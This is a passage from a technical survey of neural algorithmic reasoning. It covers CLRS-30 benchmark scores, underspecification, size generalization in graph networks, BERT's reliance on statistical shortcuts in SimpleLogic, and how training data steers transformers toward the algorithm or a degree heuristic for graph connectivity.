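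The original message-passing baseline scored only 3.92% with the simple matching algorithm and 2.49% with the faster Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm. Guessing among the 49 places where a 16-letter pattern can start would score about 2%. Ibarz and colleagues varied the pattern length in training, along with much else, and reached 78.67% with the simple algorithm and 19.51% with Knuth–Morris–Pratt. Both tasks have the same inputs and correct answers, so fixed pattern lengths cannot fully explain the remaining failures. How much fixed lengths contributed to the earlier failures is unknown.

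In random text of any size, wrong starting positions also rarely match more than the first few letters of the pattern. With four equally likely letters, a wrong position matches the first six letters once in 4,096 cases. A test text has at most 48 wrong positions, so a rule that compared only six letters would go wrong in about 1% of the tests. The same rule would fail constantly on repetitive text, the kind of input that Knuth–Morris–Pratt was designed to handle well. No published test shows a network using such a rule.

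The sorting tasks have practically no ties because their inputs are drawn uniformly from (0,1). Rodionov and Prokhorenkova reasoned that positions, which sorting needs only to order equal elements, could therefore mislead a network without helping it. They removed positions from the input, and their best version scored 98.74%, well above earlier models.

The design alone shows that the network cannot sort lists with repeated values. If two elements have the same value and no position, the network receives identical inputs for both and computes identical vectors. A correct answer requires one of them to point to the other and not the reverse, which the network cannot produce. It can make both point to each other or both point to the same third element, but neither gives a sorted list. The reliance on values without positions was deliberate and may well have helped on distinct values, but the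 score of 98.74% applies only to sorting distinct numbers.

### The number of steps to run

Veličković and colleagues take the number of times the network applies its processor from the reference algorithm's run, in both training and testing. Their published software packages the true length of each run with the inputs and hints, separately from the answers.

For some algorithms this number depends only on the size of the input. For others it depends on the answer. The table follows from how the textbook algorithms work:

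| Algorithm | What determines the number of rounds | What the number reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | Length of the list | Nothing |
| Breadth-first search | Distance to the farthest reachable node | Depth of the search |
| Bellman–Ford, if it stops once nothing changes | Most edges on any cheapest path | Depth of the answer |
| Simple string matching, if it stops at the first match | How far along the match is | Roughly where the match is |
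| Jarvis' march, which finds the outline of a set of points | Number of corners | Size of the answer |

On the five-node graph from the opening section, a network given the search's step count of three can infer that some node is three edges from the source, which is a small part of the answer. In string matching, the step count could narrow the answer to a few positions.

No experiment shows a network exploiting the true number of steps, and a network doesn't need it to score well on breadth-first search. Mahdavi and colleagues ran 32 steps on every input and still scored 100%, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova scored 99.95% with five steps per node. A direct test would give the wrong number of steps to a network that normally receives the true one, and check whether its answers change accordingly.

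The evidence from sorting concerns how many steps a network gets, rather than what the step count reveals about the input. Networks trained without hints scored between 68.50% and 81.32% on the four sorting tasks, although the correct outputs are the same for all four. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova attribute the spread to the different step counts. If information leaked by the step count had helped, quicksort and heapsort should have scored highest, because their running time depends on the order of the list, but they scored lowest. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's own model, the choice among four step counts made almost no difference, with scores between 89.66% and 91.05% and standard errors of about 8 points. Their explanation therefore doesn't carry over to this newer design, though it may hold for the older one.

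### A limit for hard problems

A better generator could remove most of these regularities, but Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that any efficient generator of labeled data for an NP-hard problem samples only from an easier subproblem.

If a set of cities has a round trip shorter than a given length, the trip itself is a short proof of that. When no such trip exists, nobody knows a form of short proof that works in general, and most computer scientists believe there is none. This belief is the assumption that NP and coNP are different classes of problems.

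Suppose a generator quickly turns random numbers into an input with its correct label. Anyone who has those numbers can rerun the generator and confirm that it returns the same input and label, so the numbers are a short proof of the label, even when the label is "no". If the generator could produce every possible input, every "no" would have a short proof, which contradicts the assumption. The generator must therefore miss some inputs, and those it can produce form a subproblem in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs.

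The argument does not identify the missing inputs or show that a network would exploit their absence. It also assumes that the generator is fast. A slow exact solver can label arbitrary inputs, though in practice only if they are small.

Veličković and colleagues cite this result as a reason for leaving NP-hard tasks out of their benchmark. For the thirty tasks they kept, an efficient algorithm can label any valid input, so a generator can include trees, chains, repeated values and, where the algorithm allows them, negative weights.

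## Why a near-perfect validation score does not identify the algorithm

When a generator leaves out trees, repeated values or negative weights, many functions fit all the data it produces. Training returns one of them, and the validation score cannot show which one because the validation inputs come from the same generator. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. People often treat such predictors as interchangeable, although they can behave very differently on other inputs.

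One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows roughly as $e^{(\beta - 1/D)t}$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which one infected person infects others and $D$ is how many days the infection lasts. Early case counts therefore determine $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both a 5-day infection with $\beta = 0.3$ and a 20-day infection with $\beta = 0.15$. In the standard model, the 5-day infection peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the 20-day infection with about 30%. If gradient descent fits the model to the early counts, the forecast depends on the parameter values it starts from.

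D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where relying on a misleading cue in the training data improves validation accuracy, so a predictor has to give up some of that accuracy to behave well elsewhere. Algorithmic tasks involve no such conflict. The exact algorithm scores 100% on inputs from every generator, so if a network can represent it, it is always one of the best-scoring solutions, though not the only one.

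To detect underspecification, researchers can train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then compare the trained networks on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to check one particular requirement. If the validation scores are similar but the stress-test scores vary, whether a network meets the requirement depends on the random seed.

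### Networks with perfect validation scores on CLRS-30

The results of Mahdavi and colleagues on CLRS-30 have this form, with the 64-node test graphs as the stress test. These are some of their scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Processor | Validation (16 nodes) | Test (64 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | Message passing | 100.00% | 88.92% |
| Articulation points | Attention | 100.00% | 69.59% |
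| Bridges | Plain average of both | 100.00% | 98.69% |
| Bridges | Learned weighting of both | 100.00% | 82.57% |
| Sorting | Message passing | 100.00% | 10.06% |

Validation scores give no basis for choosing between the two articulation-point networks. On bridges, the learned weighting's results also varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 17.44 points across runs.

The same thing happens within a single training run. On bridges, the test score climbed from around 30% to above 90% after the validation score was already almost perfect. A network can keep changing then because the cross-entropy loss still falls as correct answers become more confident, even when no answer changes. Early stopping, the common practice of ending training once the validation score stops improving, could have kept the 30% network. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore train to the end and keep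 the last of the models that share the highest validation accuracy. That rule works on bridges, but it doesn't help decide how long to train.

Selecting networks on larger graphs would be better only for properties that the generator varies. It would still have favored the bridge network that scored 98.69%, which failed on the twin graphs.

The most detailed evidence comes from the matrix-chain task, which asks for the order of multiplying a series of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. All the models reached 99.5% in validation, but some scored around 60% on the larger inputs and others around 80%. The spread was large even among runs that started from identical weights, so smaller differences, presumably in the order of the training examples, were enough to produce different solutions. Randomly spacing the position features reduced the spread. With the message-passing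 processor, the average test score rose from 73.65% to 92.34%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.55 points to 0.53. Much of the spread therefore probably came from differences in how the models used the positions, which validation could not detect because the positions in its inputs are always spaced 1/16 apart.

Mahdavi and colleagues also looked at the networks that lie between these solutions. For two trained networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they measured both scores at

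$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If validation accuracy were a good guide to test accuracy, the two curves would rise and fall together. On the matrix-chain task they did not. The pair of networks with the larger gap in test accuracy had the smallest dip in validation accuracy between them, and along the first half of that path one score tended to rise while the other fell. On another path, validation accuracy dipped twice and test accuracy once. They repeated the exercise on three more tasks, and on one path the highest test accuracy coincided with the lowest validation accuracy.

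The dips alone are weak evidence that the networks compute different functions. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change its function, but averaging the original and reordered weights usually produces a network that performs poorly. The mismatch between the curves matters more, because it means that a finer search guided by validation accuracy could lead away from the networks that do well on larger inputs.

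### Solutions that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) proved in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that graph networks have such solutions under quite general conditions. After $d$ rounds of message passing, a node's output can depend only on what lies within $d$ edges of it. They describe these surroundings with a $d$-pattern. A node's 0-pattern is its own input features, and its $d$-pattern is its $(d-1)$-pattern together with the collection of its neighbors' $(d-1)$-patterns. If the nodes have no distinguishing features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree.

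Nodes with the same $d$-pattern always get the same output, but a large enough network with a few extra layers can assign any output to each pattern in a finite set. So if large graphs contain patterns that small graphs lack, some network gives the right answer on every small graph and a wrong one on the large graphs. Training on the small graphs cannot rule out this network, because no other network has a lower loss on them.

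They apply this to Erdős–Rényi graphs that double in size while $p$ stays fixed. The benchmark has a larger jump, from 16 nodes in validation to 64 in testing. No node in a 16-node graph can have a degree above 15. In a 64-node graph with $p = 0.5$, only about 2 nodes in 100,000 have a degree of 15 or less. A network that answers correctly up to degree 15 and wrongly above it would have a perfect validation score and a test score close to zero.

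The proof shows that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues labeled graphs using a network with fixed random weights, then trained a second network of the same design on those labels, so a perfect solution was guaranteed to exist. The second network reached a validation loss near zero but still failed on larger graphs whose local structure differed from that of the training graphs.

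Mahdavi and colleagues object that the analysis is not very informative about algorithmic tasks. Their networks run for so many steps that a node's surroundings usually include the whole graph, so nearly every pattern in a larger graph is new. Bad solutions therefore exist for every task, including breadth-first search, on which their networks scored 100%. Their existence cannot explain why networks generalize to larger graphs on some tasks but not others. The training data partly determine this, in a way that the theory of graph connectivity makes precise.

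### SimpleLogic, where only the sampling changes

In CLRS-30 the test inputs are always larger than the validation inputs, so when a model fails the test, it is hard to tell whether it learned a wrong rule or has trouble with larger inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the range of sizes fixed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They trained the language model BERT on short logic problems and tested it on problems sampled from the same bounded space by a different procedure.

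Each problem has facts, if-then rules and a query. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". E and F are provable, but D is not, because nothing establishes A. The reference algorithm is forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

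The problem space, called SimpleLogic, allows 5 to 30 statements, up to four times as many rules as statements, and one to three conditions per rule. Each statement applies one of 150 adjectives to a person, as in "Alice is happy", and the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer. The reasoning depth ranges from 0 to 6. It is the depth of the shallowest proof if the query is provable, and otherwise how deep a backward search must go before every attempted proof has failed.

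Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can represent forward chaining. With $n$ layers, it can solve every problem that takes up to $n-2$ steps. In their construction, the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. In a round, attention connects each condition of a rule to any fact or conclusion with the same adjective and copies its truth value. If $s$ is the sum of a rule's three condition values, the layer then sets the truth value of the conclusion to

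$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3) - \max(0,\,s-2.4)\big].$$

Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. A true condition has a value of at least 0.8 and a false one at most 0.2. Three true conditions therefore give $s \ge 2.4$ and a result of 1, while a single false one keeps $s$ at 2.2 or below and gives 0. Zhang and colleagues set these weights by hand in a standard BERT, and it solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, the reason is not a lack of capacity.

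Zhang and colleagues did not sample uniformly from the space because more than 99.99% of the problems would have had 30 statements and 120 rules. They used two other samplers instead. Rule-Priority draws the number of statements, rules and facts, fills them in at random, picks a query and computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority first assigns true or false to each statement, then draws rules and facts consistent with those labels. They report that either sampler can produce any problem in the space. They generated 560,000 problems with each, 80,000 for every depth, and set some aside for testing.

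The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent at each reasoning depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
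| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The Rule-Priority network's results on Label-Priority problems could come from a network that had learned a few rounds of forward chaining and guessed on problems that needed more. That explanation does not fit the Label-Priority network's results on Rule-Priority problems, because accuracy would then fall with depth. The Label-Priority network scored 99.9% at depth 2 on problems from its own sampler, but on Rule-Priority problems it does worst at depth 2, with 53.0%, and improves as the problems get deeper.

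Training on both samplers did not solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues altered Label-Priority slightly, so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

### What the number of rules reveals

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical features, which are simple statistics of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. In Rule-Priority problems, 49.9% of queries are provable when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% are provable when there are 80.

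The correlation arises because entailment is monotonic, which means that adding a rule or a fact can never make a provable statement unprovable. If a sampler draws rules at random for a fixed set of statements and facts, the chance that a query is provable therefore rises with the number of rules. How fast it rises depends on the sampler, so a network that has learned the relationship from one sampler will misjudge problems from another.

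To test whether BERT used this feature, they discarded Rule-Priority problems until provable and unprovable queries were equally common at every rule count up to 80, while keeping the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset. At depth 6 the results were:

| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
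| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first network's reliance on the rule count clearly contributed to its drop from 95.5% to 88.3%. It lost 7.2 points on the balanced test, while the network trained on balanced data lost 2.6, and balancing improved accuracy on Label-Priority by almost 11 points. Zhang and colleagues go slightly too far in arguing that only the rule count can explain the drop, because the second network's loss suggests that the balanced problems are somewhat harder in themselves. The rule count is also far from the whole explanation for the errors on Label-Priority, where accuracy after balancing was still only 68.1%.

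Other features remain, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule, and balancing them together quickly becomes expensive. If a share $q$ of the problems with some feature value is provable, and $q$ is above one half, an even split can keep only a fraction $2(1-q)$ of them. The sampler must then generate at least

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, $q$ is 0.908 and $k$ about 5.5. Restricting the average rule length to a narrow band as well raises $k$ to 20, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 55.6.

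Balancing a dataset can remove particular misleading cues, but even in principle it cannot make the correct algorithm the only predictor of the label. The output of forward chaining is a feature of the problem that predicts the label perfectly, so features that approximate it must also correlate with the label. One such feature is whether two rounds of forward chaining prove the query, which correlates with the label in any dataset that contains queries provable in two rounds.

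### Follow-ups with newer models

Zhang and colleagues trained only BERT, which had to answer in a single pass, though they expected their result to extend to other neural models. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites their work in a broader argument that statistical training guarantees good results only on average and only near the training distribution. Training can still succeed without such a guarantee. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers trained on chains that needed at most four steps solved every test example, including ones that needed up to eleven, by moving along the chain step by step. However, following a chain is much simpler than SimpleLogic, and the result depended on suitable training data.

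Results on logic are more mixed. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes models trained to find truth values that satisfy a formula. The training data was balanced to discourage a shortcut based on the direction in which formulas branch. The models mostly handled unseen patterns, but standard transformers failed on even the simplest formulas that applied negation to another operator in a combination missing from training.

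In the closest follow-up, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used the same samplers but constructed pairs of problems instead of discarding problems, much like the twin graphs for bridges. They changed a few rules or facts to reverse the answer and made compensating changes to keep the problem's statistics similar. Across the combined Rule-Priority data, the correlation between rule count and answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, though they caution that more complex cues may remain.

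They then trained eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority and tested them on Label-Priority. At the depths and sizes seen in training, the pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 points when the model also trained on written forward-chaining steps, but made no measurable difference without those steps. Deeper models that answered directly nearly matched models that wrote out their steps, even on differently structured problems and problems with more statements. Proofs longer than those in training still required writing out the steps. So transformers can partly overcome the failure of 2022, but this took changes to the data, the training objective and the model.

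A high validation score also doesn't show whether a model can handle names it never saw in training. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems with written steps, then replaced the names of the statements with words that had never appeared in training. The models failed, even though the names have no bearing on the logic. These models store a vector for every word in their vocabulary, and during training the vectors of the unused words had become nearly identical, so the models could hardly tell the new names apart.

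For plain gradient descent, they prove that one training step multiplies the distance between the vectors of two unused words by at most

$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), $r$ bounds the length of the vector that enters the last layer, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives either word on any training example. As the model fits the data better, $p$ approaches zero and the factor drops below 1, so the vectors move closer together. The validation score stays high throughout because ordinary validation problems never contain the unused words. Lazić and colleagues restored generalization to new names by training on more varied names, adding a component that copies words directly from the input, and either freezing the word vectors or resetting them periodically. They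 found the same collapse in Google's much larger Gemma 3 models, among the 99 vocabulary entries that Google had left unused for later fine-tuning.

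## How the training data decides between an algorithm and a heuristic: graph connectivity

BERT had enough layers to solve every SimpleLogic problem it trained on, yet it learned to use statistical features instead of forward chaining. Graph connectivity is a simpler task, in which the network must predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) works out which training examples push a transformer toward the algorithm for this task and which push it toward a heuristic.

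### Connectivity from matrix powers

The adjacency matrix $M$ of a graph has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if every node had an edge to itself. For the path 1–2–3–4, the matrix and its next two powers are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&1\\1&2&3&2\\0&1&2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M^3=\begin{pmatrix}4&5&3&1\\5&7&6&3\\3&6&7&5\\1&3&5&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

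An entry of $M^k$ counts the walks of $k$ steps between two nodes, where a step may also stay in place. Nodes 1 and 4 are three edges apart, so their entry is 0 in $M$ and $M^2$ and becomes 1 in $M^3$. Nodes in separate parts of a graph keep a 0 in every power. Once $k$ reaches the diameter, the positive entries therefore mark exactly the connected pairs. (For a graph in several parts, the diameter here means the largest distance between any two connected nodes.)

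Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 nodes and edge probability $p = 0.08$, showing each graph once. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator. They were then tested on graphs made of two separate chains and graphs made of two separate cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all directly linked to each other. The transformers got every pair of nodes right on almost none of either kind.

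The generator does produce the double chains, but rarely. There are $20!/8$ ways to lay two ten-node chains on 20 numbered nodes, and each has probability $p^{18}(1-p)^{172}$, so a billion graphs should contain about three double chains. The generator would almost never produce two ten-node cliques.

### How far a transformer with L layers can reach

The failure on chains could mean that two layers are too few. To find out, Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified design called the Disentangled Transformer. It has no feed-forward layers, and each attention layer appends its result to the existing features instead of adding it to them, so each layer's contribution stays separate.

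Each node starts with its row of $H = [\,I \mid M\,]$, which holds the node's own identity and its list of neighbors. One layer with weight matrix $W$ computes a score for every pair of nodes and uses the scores to collect features from other nodes:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(H W H^{\top}), \qquad H' = [\,H \mid S H\,].$$

The output sums all the $n \times n$ blocks of the final $H$, and a positive entry means "connected". If $W$ is the identity matrix, the scores are $(I + M^2)/n$, and the layer appends the blocks $(I + M^2)/n$ and $(M + M^3)/n$. A single layer therefore produces $M^3$, which is enough for the four-node path.

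In the first layer, two nodes get a positive score if their neighborhoods overlap, which can happen when they are up to two edges apart. Each node then reads the other's neighbor list, which extends its reach to three edges. In the second layer, these larger neighborhoods overlap at distances of up to six edges, and reading the other node's list extends the reach to nine. Each layer triples the reach, so $L$ layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$.

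Ye and colleagues also proved that $L$ layers cannot handle diameters above $3^L$ if no weight is negative. Suppose such a network gives a positive score to two nodes that have no path between them in some graph. The proof copies the few nodes responsible for the mistake into a new graph and places a long chain beside them, giving the graph a diameter of $3^L + 1$. The network fails on this graph too, because no negative term can cancel the mistake. If the network never makes such a mistake, each layer can at most triple the distance that information travels, so the network misses connections between nodes that are $3^L + 1$ edges apart.

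Trained networks had the same limits, although their training allowed negative weights. Accuracy was above 99% for two-layer networks on 24-node graphs when pairs were up to 9 edges apart, and for three-layer networks on 64-node graphs when pairs were up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable on pairs further apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

The two ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, and $9 = 3^2$, so two layers are enough for the double chains. A two-layer network that failed on them must have learned a different computation from the one it was capable of.

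### A part that composes hops and a part that compares degrees

Ye and colleagues used a symmetry of the task to see what else the network could have learned. Renumbering the nodes of a graph changes only the numbering of the correct answers. They assumed that every layer of the network respects this symmetry. Each $n \times n$ block of the weight matrix then has one value on its diagonal and one everywhere else, so it has the form $aI + bJ$, where $J$ is the matrix filled with 1s.

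The block that compares neighbor lists with neighbor lists shows what the two numbers do. It contributes

$$M(aI + bJ)M = a\,M^2 + b\,d\,d^{\top}$$

to the scores, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbors of node $i$ plus one. The term with $a$ composes hops, because it is positive only if the two nodes have a neighbor in common or are themselves neighbors. The term with $b$ gives nodes $i$ and $j$ a score of $b\,d_i d_j$, which depends only on their degrees. In deeper layers, the $b$ term uses counts of longer walks from each node instead of plain degrees, but it still broadcasts them to the whole graph without regard to who is connected to whom.

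Guessing from degrees works fairly well on random graphs because a node without neighbors is connected to nothing, and nodes with many neighbors usually belong to the largest component. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* gives two disjoint cliques as an example where this fails. In two cliques of ten, every $d_i$ is 10, so the degree part gives every pair a score of $100b$, whether or not the nodes share a clique. The composing part gives $10a$ within a clique and 0 across cliques. In two chains, every inner node has $d_i = 3$, so the degree part again does not distinguish between the chains.

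Networks trained from random weights without any symmetry constraint ended up close to this form. One can therefore split a trained weight matrix into its two parts and measure each part's share of the matrix's squared size.

### Which training graphs strengthen which part

The two parts compete during training. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the network assigns to nodes $i$ and $j$ being connected, and let $D_{ij}$ be how much their score rises when the degree part grows. With non-negative weights $D_{ij}$ is never negative. For the loss that Ye and colleagues analyzed, training shrinks the degree part if, on average over the training graphs,

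$$\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;>\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1 - q_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\, D_{ij},$$

and strengthens it if the inequality points the other way. Unconnected pairs count against the degree part because it raises their scores too. Connected pairs count in its favor, but only as long as the network underrates them. A connected pair with $q_{ij} = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01 in the sum, while one with $q_{ij} = 0.01$ has a weight of 99.

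Early in training the network underrates nearly all connected pairs, so both parts grow. In a one-layer network trained on 8-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the composing part has learned the connected pairs within its reach, and their weights in the sum are close to zero. Pairs that are too far apart still get no score from the composing part, however long training continues, and each of them pushes strongly for the degree part. The effect of a training graph thus depends on whether its diameter is within the network's capacity of $3^L$:

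| Training graph | Composing part | Degree part |
|---|---|---|
| In several components, within capacity | Grows | Shrinks once the network has learned the easy pairs |
| Connected, within capacity | Grows | Grows until the network has learned all pairs |
| Connected, beyond capacity | Grows only through pairs within reach | Grows |

Training on connected graphs never penalizes the degree heuristic, because "connected" is the correct answer for every pair of nodes. Even a training set of shallow graphs must therefore include some with several components for the network to unlearn the heuristic.

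### Removing the graphs that are too deep

This suggests fixing the problem by removing from the training set every graph whose diameter exceeds the network's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this on one-layer simplified transformers, whose capacity is 3, with 8-node graphs and $p = 0.2$. The network learned a mixture from the unrestricted graphs, but when it was trained on the restricted ones, the composing part made up nearly 100% of the weight matrix.

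They then varied the cutoff and tested the networks on pairs of chains whose ends were two or three edges apart. Networks trained on graphs with diameters up to 3 handled both lengths. With a cutoff of 2, the networks solved only the shorter chains, and with a cutoff of 4, they had trouble with both. So the training graphs had to include distances at the limit of the network's capacity but not those just beyond it.

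The training data can include some graphs deeper than the cutoff. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small share of these graphs, the network still solved the chains perfectly as long as the composing part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. Below that, accuracy on single pairs fell roughly in line with the composing part's share.

The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer. After training on 20-node graphs with diameters of at most 9, it could solve the double chains, while the same network trained on unrestricted graphs could not. It also did better on the double cliques.

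The cutoff removed only a minority of the training graphs. Any graph that is too deep contains two nodes exactly ten edges apart. The expected number of such pairs in a 20-node graph with $p = 0.08$ is at most

$$\frac{20!}{2 \cdot 9!}\; p^{10} (1-p)^{45} \cdot 0.84^{9} \approx 0.18.$$

The first factor counts the possible ten-edge paths. The second is the probability that all ten edges are present, and the third is the probability that no other edge joins two nodes of the path. The last is the probability that none of the nine remaining nodes creates a shorter route by itself. So at most 18% of the graphs were too deep, and removing them was enough to change what the network learned.

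The cutoff removed the graphs with the longest paths, which were the most similar to the ten-node chains in path length. If the original network had failed because its training data contained too few long paths, removing these graphs should have worsened performance. Instead, performance improved, as the theory predicts.

A low score on unfamiliar graphs could have come from too few layers, trouble handling unusual inputs, or a wrong rule. The capacity result rules out too few layers for the double chains, and the decomposition shows that the network learned a wrong rule, based on node degrees. In the one-layer networks, the size of the degree part of the weights also reveals the problem before anyone has found a test graph that triggers it.

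Inspecting a network's weights can reveal rules that tests miss. *MINAR* (2026) describes a graph network that learned shortest paths and reachability together and scored 100% on reachability in a large out-of-distribution test. The network decided reachability by computing each node's distance from the source and comparing it with a fixed threshold. This rule should misclassify reachable nodes that are far enough from the source, although no graph in the test exposed this.

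### Assumptions behind the result

The proofs about training cover only the simplified transformer with non-negative weights and the layer-by-layer symmetry. Experiments that relaxed these assumptions gave matching results, which is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on them. But even the "standard" transformers in these experiments were somewhat unusual, with one attention head per layer and ReLU attention instead of the usual softmax. It remains open whether the limit of $3^L$ and the effect of the cutoff carry over to larger softmax models.

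Ye and colleagues' proof that the degree part vanishes applies only if unconnected pairs outweigh the connected pairs that the network underrates when training ends. This condition depends on the trained network as well as the data, so one cannot fully check it in advance. Even without a degree part, the composing part may not use its full range. For example, a one-layer network can combine nodes' identities with their neighbors' lists and reach only two edges, which may be what happened with the cutoff of 2.

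The theorem's clearest case of a harmful graph, one that is both connected and too deep, is also rare in the experiment on standard transformers. At 20 nodes and $p = 0.08$, an average graph has about four nodes with no neighbors, and only about 2% of graphs have no such nodes, so at most about 2% are connected. Nearly all the graphs that the cutoff removed must therefore have had several components, and so contained pairs pushing in both directions. The inequality above still applies to these graphs, but the theorem does not determine which side is larger. The success of the cutoff suggests that the distant pairs outweighed the others.

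Using the cutoff requires knowing the network's capacity, and the one-layer experiments show that a cutoff one edge too high or too low can spoil the result. In the simplified design, capacity follows from the number of layers. In other designs one would have to measure it, for example by finding the distance at which a trained network's accuracy drops. Capacity isn't fixed in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained such a transformer to decide reachability over one to five edges, using five to eight repetitions. On queries of up to 12 edges, a sharp boundary separated those it could solve from those it could not, and this boundary moved outward as the number of repetitions increased.

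Keeping the training data within the model's capacity is also not enough for every task. BERT had the capacity to solve all the SimpleLogic problems but still learned to rely on heuristics. Connectivity may be easier because, in this design, the only alternative to composing hops is a single family of degree-based scores, and training on graphs with several components directly penalizes those scores. A logic problem has many more statistics that correlate with its answer.

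Other work on connectivity suggests causes besides capacity. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers trained on grids learned the task almost perfectly, while those trained on disconnected chains did not generalize. The paper proposes that a network can place a grid's nodes in a low-dimensional space where connections are easy to infer, but cannot do this for separate chains. This is compatible with the capacity explanation, since long chains may also exceed a network's reach. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) keeps the task and the type of random graph fixed and finds that the kind of supervision determines whether the network learns to track all the nodes at the edge of the search simultaneously.

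The closest result for another algorithm is in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, where Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search by gradient-based training and apply it to unseen graphs. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The data matter here too, since the proof requires a curated set of search traces that treats all node numberings alike. The network writes out the search one node at a time, so longer paths need more output steps, but two layers are enough for exact search at any depth. Extra layers let the network look further ahead when it chooses a branch, up to $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges with $k \ge 3$ layers. The paper doesn't address which training data would produce a heuristic instead of the algorithm.

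Most networks on CLRS-30 should be less exposed to this problem. Their processor runs as many steps as the reference algorithm, so in breadth-first search a message has time to reach the farthest reachable node. No training graph then exceeds the network's capacity in the sense used here. If such a network learned a heuristic, the cause would have to be something else, such as random graphs lacking certain kinds of bridges.

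## Whether supervised intermediate steps make a model follow the algorithm

The bridge-finding network, BERT on SimpleLogic and the connectivity transformers all learned from final answers alone. Hints add a target for every step, so they should penalize a network that reaches the answer some other way. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), networks are trained to match the algorithm's trajectory mainly so that they generalize to larger inputs.

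### The case for hints and its gaps

An algorithm can be written as a rule $F$ that turns each state into the next, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. In insertion sort, the state includes the current order of the list. For the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, inserting the 3 changes the order to 2, 3, 4, 6, 7. If a network learns a step rule $G$ that agrees with $F$ on every state, it produces the same states as the algorithm for any number of steps, and therefore on inputs of any size.

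But $G$ is trained only on states from the training trajectories. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that 6 of 23 trained networks failed on deep graphs even though they reproduced every training hint. Small errors also add up. A network that gets the whole state right 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors, completes 15 steps without a mistake in 86% of runs, but 63 steps in only 53%.

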